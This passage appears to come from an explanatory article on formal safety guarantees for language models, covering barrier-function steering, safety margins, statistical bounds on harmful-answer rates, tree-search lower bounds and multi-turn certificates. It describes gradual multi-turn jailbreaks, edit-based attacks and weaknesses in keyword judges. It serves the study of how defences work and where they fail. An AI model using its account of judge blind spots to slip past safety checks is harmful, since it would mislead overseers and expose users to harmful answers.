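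Developers can also train separate barriers for different kinds of harm and combine them. BarrierSteer uses a smooth substitute for the lowest of the barrier values b₁, b₂ and so on:

B = −(1/κ) · ln(e^(−κb₁) + e^(−κb₂) + …).

B is never above the lowest barrier value, so a state with B ≥ 0 satisfies every barrier. Using 14 barriers reduced Qwen2's rate of harmful answers from 22.8% to 0.9%, compared with an average of 4.7% for a single barrier.

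Achieving that result may have made the model much less useful. If all 14 barriers have the same value b, then B = b − ln(14)/κ. B would be only 0.03 lower than b with the κ = 100 used in the main tests, but it is 264 lower with the κ = 0.01 used in this experiment. The method then requires enormous corrections, and α was 1 as well. Tran and colleagues did not report usefulness in this experiment. In a separate test on Gemma, lowering κ from 100 to 1 cut the general-knowledge score from 71% to 44%.

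### What the barrier theorem covers

Tran and colleagues prove that their correction satisfies the barrier condition, but they say this does not give a worst-case safety guarantee. Finite training data cannot determine the right label for every possible hidden state. Even if the barrier classifies a hidden state as safe, the later layers and the choice of tokens can produce unsafe text.

The proof also makes a simplifying assumption that the hidden state moves exactly as the controller commands and otherwise stands still. Kim describes such a system as trivially safe. A language model is more like the cart with inertia, because the text it has already written influences its next hidden state whatever the controller does. Tran and colleagues apply the simplification to only one token at a time and check the state again at the next. This limits the error but does not prove that a safe correction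 always exists.

A barrier proof also allows the state to come arbitrarily close to the boundary, where a small error is enough to cross it. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, address this with a penalty that grows without limit as the safety value h falls toward a chosen margin ε:

V(h) = ln(h/(h − ε)).

With ε = 0.1, the penalty is 0.22 at h = 0.5, 0.69 at h = 0.2 and 4.6 at h = 0.101. Their controller keeps V bounded, so h can never reach the margin. They prove that h never falls below the lower of its starting value and a chosen target, as long as the system stays in a region where the controller can influence h.

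The margin can compensate for a known error in the classifier. The method needs a smooth classifier, so developers may have to replace the original with a smooth copy. If the two never differ by more than η, a margin of ε on the copy guarantees a margin of at least ε − η on the original, which is 0.07 when ε = 0.1 and η = 0.03. But η measures only the difference between the two classifiers, and both may differ from what people consider harmful.

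Singh and colleagues state that their guarantees concern an idealized transformer and its toxicity score, not a deployed language model. In their model, text generation is a continuous process and the controller can change the first token's vector without limit. They tested the method in simulations on a small transformer.

### Counting harmful answers

Developers can bound how often a model's answers are harmful without analyzing its hidden states. They then don't have to work out how those states affect the answers, but the bound still doesn't cover what people do with an answer.

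The simplest method is to sample answers, have a judge mark the harmful ones and compute a Clopper–Pearson interval (1934). If the true rate of harmful answers is p, the probability that n independent answers are all harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. For n = 1,000, this probability is 5% when p = 0.3% and smaller for any higher rate. After 1,000 harmless answers, developers can therefore state with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 0.3%.

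If some answers are harmful, the interval also has a lower end. The upper end is the harm rate at which there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing the observed number of harmful answers or fewer, and the lower end is the rate at which there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing that number or more. Four harmful answers in 1,000 give an interval from 0.11% to 1.02%. For zero harmful answers in 1,000, the two-sided method raises the upper limit to 0.37%, because it allows a 2.5% rather than a 5% chance of error on that side.

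A sample of 1,000 harmless answers does not rule out a harm rate of 0.3%, which would mean about 3,000 harmful answers over a million uses. Developers would need about three million harmless answers in a row to lower the upper limit on that rate to one in a million. Kim's million successful trials would support a limit of three in a million, and only under the conditions of those trials.

### Proving that a model is not perfectly safe

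Harmful answers from a well-trained model are very unlikely, so sampling rarely finds them and the lower end of the interval is usually zero. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) compute a better lower bound for a given prompt by searching for harmful answers directly.

A language model's possible answers form a branching tree, with one branch for each possible next token. The probability of reaching a point in the tree is the product of the token probabilities along the way. If a harmful opening consists of three tokens with probabilities of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.5, the model produces it with probability 0.0001. Nazeri and colleagues assume that an answer that has become harmful stays harmful however it continues, so all of this probability counts toward the rate of harmful answers. If the search finds a separate harmful opening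 with probability 0.00003, that rate is at least 0.00013.

The bound can only rise as the search continues. It is also certain given the judge's verdicts, whereas a Clopper–Pearson limit has some chance of being wrong.

To guide the search, Nazeri and colleagues find a direction in the model's internal states by subtracting the average state for 64 harmless answers from the average for 64 harmful ones. They then explore fairly likely openings whose states point in that direction. If the direction is misleading, the search finds fewer harmful answers and the bound is weaker but still valid, because it depends only on the probabilities of the answers found. A safety representation can thus be useful in a proof even if nobody can guarantee its accuracy.

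In the experiments, each method could generate 1,000 tokens, enough for roughly ten to a hundred complete answers. Random sampling found no harmful answer in any setting. The table gives the largest lower bound for each prompt and the 95% upper limit from sampling in the same setting.

| Subject of the prompt | Model | Proven lower bound | Upper limit from sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosives, for an authorized user | Phi-4 | 0.00000000000003 | 28% |
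| Explosives, for an attack | Llama 3.2, 3B | 0.0000006 | 4.9% |
| Breaking into a Wi-Fi network | Llama 3.2, 3B | 0.00000004 | 9.2% |
| Robbing a bank | Llama 3.2, 3B | 0.0000013 | 10% |

For the bank robbery prompt, the lower bound is an average of 1.3 harmful answers per million uses. The upper bound is about 75,000 times as high, so the true rate remains very uncertain. More sampling would reduce the upper bound.

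A lower bound on how often a model gives harmful answers can refute a claim that the model is safe enough, but cannot support one. If developers promise fewer than one harmful answer in ten million, a proven lower bound of 1.3 in a million shows that they have broken the promise. A lower bound of one in a billion would not show that they have kept it, because the search may have missed most of the harmful answers. Those it finds are useful for further safety training.

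In the first three experiments, the judge was a short list of forbidden words. It classified one answer as harmful that warned that breaking into networks is illegal, then named a common tool for analyzing network traffic. With such a judge, the theorem correctly bounds the probability that certain words appear, which is only loosely related to the probability of harm.

### Certificates for whole conversations

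An attacker can also spread a harmful request over several messages. If a model stays safe with probability at least 0.95 in each turn, regardless of the earlier turns, it stays safe through ten turns with probability at least 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. For 50 turns, the guaranteed probability is only about 8%.

*Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, August 2026) presents a method intended to give better bounds. The method represents the conversation so far as a vector, sorts these vectors into clusters, and estimates how likely the model is to stay safe within a cluster and when the conversation moves to another one. Suppose a 20-turn conversation has three riskier moves between clusters, each safe with probability 0.7, and the other 17 turns are each safe with probability 0.98. The bound is then 0.98¹⁷ × 0.7³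 = 24%. Using a single worst-case probability of 0.9 for every turn would give 12%.

Their other idea, safety persistence, resembles a barrier condition that can fail with some probability. It assumes that in each turn, with probability at least β, the conversation stays safe and keeps at least a fixed share of its distance from the unsafe region. The conversation then stays safe for k turns with probability at least βᵏ. This bound still decays exponentially, falling to 36% after 50 turns when β = 0.98. Liu and colleagues prove that without such assumptions, no bound better than the simple product is possible in general.

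Liu and colleagues show how persistence could follow from Lipschitz bounds. If the attacker's changes, the variation in the model's answers and the normal course of the conversation can together move the vector by at most m per turn, a conversation further than m from the unsafe region cannot become unsafe in the next turn. But each turn can reduce that distance by up to m. With m = 1.2 and a starting distance of 10, the first eight turns are certain to be safe, but the ninth may not be. The argument also fails at the first turn if m is larger than the starting distance, which they say happens in many practical settings. They therefore estimate β from samples in their experiments.

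The formal guarantee also assumes that each attacker message differs from a reference message by only a few character edits, at most five in the main tests. It does not cover an attacker who starts with harmless questions about home improvement and gradually works toward instructions for picking a lock. Liu and colleagues tested such an attack anyway. The figures are the probabilities, in percent, that the whole conversation stays safe.

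| Model | Five turns: certified, measured | Ten turns: certified, measured |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55, 78 | 32, 62 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51, 74 | 28, 58 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 44, 65 | 22, 49 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 40, 62 | 18, 45 |
| Llama 2, 7B | 36, 55 | 13, 38 |
| Vicuna, 7B | 28, 46 | 8, 30 |

Liu and colleagues report in the text that measured safety exceeds the certified bound by 0.19 to 0.30, although the smallest gap in their results table is 0.18, for Vicuna. A valid bound must lie below the measured safety for the attacks it covers, so the gap is consistent with the certificate but doesn't confirm it, because a stronger attack could lower the measured figure. The gradual attack in these tests follows fixed templates, and they acknowledge that it is weaker than the published attack it imitates. They cite reports that the original succeeds almost every time in fewer than ten turns.

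A more basic weakness is that the certified figures rely on the share of safe answers across 100 random edits per cluster in the experiments, while the definition requires the probability of safety against the worst permitted message. If one edited message in 100 always produces a harmful answer and the rest never do, this share is about 99%, but the probability of safety is zero against an attacker who sends that message.

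The judge is crude as well. By default, it marks an answer safe if it contains a refusal phrase such as "I cannot", and unsafe if it contains a listed phrase such as "how to make" without a refusal. It would therefore pass an answer that refuses and then helps, and could fail a harmless recipe. When a neural classifier replaced this judge, the certified figure for Llama 2 over five turns fell from 36% to 33%, and the measured figure rose from 55% to 59%.

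### What remains to trust

All these methods address harm more directly than limits on slopes or weights do, but each relies on a definition of harm and a choice of relevant inputs that come from outside the mathematics.

| Method | What the mathematics bounds | What defines harm | Which inputs it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| BarrierSteer | Hidden states in a simplified model | A classifier's labels for whole answers | No stated set of prompts |
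| Random sampling | The rate of harmful answers, with stated confidence | A judge of answers | Prompts drawn in the same way as the sample |
| Tree search | The lowest possible rate of harmful answers | A judge of answers | One fixed prompt |
| Conversation certificate | The chance that every turn is safe | Refusal phrases and keywords, or a classifier | Messages within a few edits of a reference |

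If the judge overlooks harmful answers at random, developers can correct for it. For example, if the judge catches 70% of them, the limit of 0.3% after 1,000 clean answers rises to 0.3%/0.7, or about 0.43%. But if the judge always overlooks one kind of harm, no number of samples will reveal it. BarrierSteer is especially vulnerable to this problem because the same classifier labeled the training answers and scored the tests.

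People can check a judge by reviewing a random sample of the answers it passed. If they review 1,000 and find none harmful, they can state with 95% confidence that at most 0.3% of all the answers it passes are harmful by their standards. This limit no longer depends on the judge's accuracy.

It is harder to know which prompts a model will receive. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 always produces a harmful answer. A random sample of 1,000 prompts then has a 90% chance of missing it. The limit of 0.3% is still correct for ordinary use, where the rate is 0.01%, but an attacker who finds the prompt can send it every time, which raises the rate to 100%.

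Developers can remove this uncertainty by restricting what users can send. If a customer service system accepts only 200 fixed prompts, the developers can test each one. If they sample 826 answers to each prompt, about 165,000 in total, and all are harmless, they can state with 95% confidence that no prompt produces harmful answers more than 1% of the time. That limit holds even if an attacker chooses which of these prompts to send.
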